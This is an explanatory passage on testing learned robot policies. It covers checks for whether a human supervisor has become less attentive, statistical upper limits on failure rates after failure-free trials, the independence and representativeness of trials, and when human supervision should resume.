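The most direct way to check whether the helper is as attentive as before is to bring back an old version of the policy for an hour without telling them. In the example, an equally attentive helper would again take over about 38 times. If they take over only about 19 times, the helper has changed. The old policy is more dangerous, so this check needs the same physical protection as the tests without a helper.

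| Check | If the robot has improved | If the helper has become less attentive |
|---|---|---|
| Bring back an old policy without telling the helper | Takeovers return to their old level | Takeovers stay low |
| Stage harmless hazards at random times | The helper catches as many as before, just as quickly | The helper misses more or reacts later |
| Ask a rested person to watch recordings without knowing their date | They see fewer dangerous moments in the new ones | They see about as many in the new ones |
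| Test the frozen policy alone | Fewer attempted hazards than before | About as many as before |

Staged hazards are also useful outside robotics. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends showing harmless but incorrect proposals to people who approve AI programs' decisions, to test whether they still notice errors. The program blocks these proposals before they take effect.

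The robot can improve while the helper gets worse at catching hazards, so one check may not be enough. If the robot makes half as many dangerous attempts and the helper misses more of the staged hazards, the policy has improved but the helper needs rest or a replacement.

### How many episodes are enough

Even a perfect test result leaves some uncertainty. If the robot fails in a share p of all episodes, the chance that it gets through n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

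(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The joystick study's final tests had 21 episodes. If a robot had no failures in that many episodes, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133, so the result would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 13 per cent.

| Episodes without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
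|---|---|
| 21 | 13.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 episodes, 3/n is a good approximation. HIL-SERL's 100 successes out of 100 on each task are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent. *Physical AI* (2026) gives a slightly higher limit of 16.8 per cent for 20 successes in 20 trials because it uses a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5 per cent at each end.

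Twenty-one episodes are enough to expose a serious fault. The robot that takes the short route falls on 20 per cent of its trips, so its chance of completing all 21 without a fall is 0.8²¹, or about 0.9 per cent. A robot that falls on 5 per cent of its trips would pass the same test 34 per cent of the time.

The team has to fix the number of episodes in advance. If it stops as soon as the results look good, the limits in the table no longer hold. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent with one failure allowed, a team has to plan for 473 episodes instead of 300. It can't run 300, see a failure and then add 173.

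Comparing the helped and unhelped copies takes many episodes too. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives the example of two policies that succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83 per cent) and 11 of 17 (65 per cent). Even with that gap, there is still about an 11 per cent chance that the second policy is better. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a test that lets a team check the results after every trial and stop early without losing statistical validity. It needed up to 70 per cent fewer trials than standard methods, and was faster with detailed scores than with a simple pass or fail. For a ledge, a suitable score might be the robot's closest distance to the edge.

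Even a 1 per cent rate is far too high for a catastrophe. At that rate, a robot that makes 50 trips a day for 250 days a year would fall about 125 times a year. To show that it would fall less than once a year on average, the team would need about 37,500 trips without a fall, which would take more than 800 hours at 80 seconds each. Most teams can't test for that long, so they have a strong reason to leave the barrier in place whatever the test results.

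### When the calculation applies

The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent and representative of normal use. The joystick study's 21 episodes started from only seven positions. If a frozen policy drives almost the same path each time it starts from the same place, the 21 episodes provide little more information than seven. For seven episodes without a failure, the limit is 35 per cent. *Physical AI* also points out that robot trials may be related because they share a set-up, an operator or a continuous session. Spreading the tests over several days and varying the positions of objects can help.

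Trials are representative if they have the same mix of conditions as the robot's later work. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) includes objects, lighting, background and table texture in that mix. A tester cannot use three hundred trips across a dry floor to put an upper limit on how often the robot will slip on a wet one.

Rare dangers need their own tests. If people leave a barrier open on one trip in 50, only about six in 300 ordinary trips will include that danger. If the team instead stages an open barrier 300 times and the robot never falls, the robot would fall in that situation at most about 1 per cent of the time. Such falls would then happen on no more than 0.02 per cent of all trips. Ordinary testing would need about 15,000 trips to show the same. The result depends on realistic staging and on knowing how often people leave the barrier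 open.

### When to bring the helper back

A test result applies to the policy, the robot and the setting that the team tested. Supervision should resume if any of these changes in a way that could affect a hazard, for example through new flooring, a heavier load, worn wheels, a moved camera or children in the building. A software update can matter even if the policy stays the same. *Physical AI* notes that changing the control rate or the history of observations changes the system under test. If the robot starts learning again, its policy is no longer the one that passed the test.

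The helper should also return after a dangerous attempt, even if a safeguard prevented harm. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* suggests focusing human attention on the moments before irreversible contact, situations the policy has not trained on, cases where signals conflict about whether the robot succeeded, and changes to any component that affects safety.

The team should not count earlier successes towards the new total unless it has good reason to think the change does not affect the hazard. After a change of flooring, for example, the team should repeat the braking and ledge tests with physical protection before it lets the robot drive alone. If the helper has not used the joystick for several weeks, the team should also time the helper's responses again, because the earlier measurements may no longer apply.
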